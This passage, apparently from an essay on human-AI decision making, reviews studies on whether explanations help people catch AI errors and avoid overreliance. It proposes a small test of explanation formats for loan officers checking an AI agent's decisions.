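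This is weaker support for explanations than it seems. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. The gain over people working alone could also come from greater compliance with the agent rather than better judgment. In the invented example, if the agent were right on 95% of cases, the explanations would increase the gain over officers working alone even though they made officers worse at catching errors.

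Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of whether people accept an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Changing how the AI presented its advice, such as by adding explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

Recent trials have had mixed results too. Cau and Spano divided 288 people into six groups and asked each person to decide eight loan applications. Feature attributions did not significantly improve accuracy. The benefit of counterfactuals is less certain than the paper's headline result suggests, because the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set for their main test (p = 0.015, when they required 0.01). A stronger result appeared only in a later, exploratory analysis.

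Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of help with meal planning. Accuracy improved significantly when people saw the AI's confidence, but not when the AI asked them reflective questions or when they rated their own confidence. Only 18 people used each kind, so the study cannot show that one works better than another.

### Does it help to make errors easier to detect?

Vasconcelos and colleagues' account explains many of these results. Highlighting a route through a huge maze saves a lot of work, but highlighting words in a short beer review saves little, because a careful reader has to read the review anyway. The account may also explain why people and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, since an expert on birds can easily spot a wrong identification. It also fits Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' finding that links to sources reduced reliance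 on wrong answers.

Johnson's experiment is harder to explain in this way. In it, 52 people diagnosed imaginary creatures from X-rays, with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases and gave no explanations. Some participants read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50, while others read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50. If overreliance came only from saving effort, the higher stakes should have reduced it, as higher pay did in the maze studies. The higher-stakes group took longer over each case, but it accepted more wrong advice and was no more accurate.

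The difference may lie in what the extra effort could achieve. People who follow a route to a wall know that the AI is wrong, but studying an ambiguous X-ray may only make them less sure of their own opinion. Johnson suggests that people in that position defer to the AI under pressure, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Faster checking isn't enough either. With the new display for Magentic-UI, people who caught errors seemed to do so sooner, but people did not catch more errors.

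The explanation must therefore contain evidence that would look different if the AI were wrong, and the reader must be able to recognise the difference. The maze routes met both conditions. The biased medical models' explanations contained a warning sign, but many clinicians did not use it. A green tick based on the agent's own claim fails the first condition, because it looks the same whether the claim is true or false.

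The studies may conflict partly because they differed in ways unrelated to the explanations. Only some used an AI that was much better than the participants, and some planted many errors while others planted none. Nobody can separate these causes using the published averages alone, so a direct test would have to vary how much effort checking takes while keeping the AI's accuracy and the planted errors the same.

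The lender could run a small version of this test before its main experiment. It would give officers files in which the agent has counted one missed payment twice and time how long they take to find the mistake. One version of the explanation would state that missed payments contributed most to the refusal. Another would show the two bank statement entries side by side, with the same date and amount. If the second version helps officers find more duplicates without rejecting more genuine entries, the lender should use it for this kind of error. A different error, such as a payslip that the agent never read, would need a different explanation and another test.
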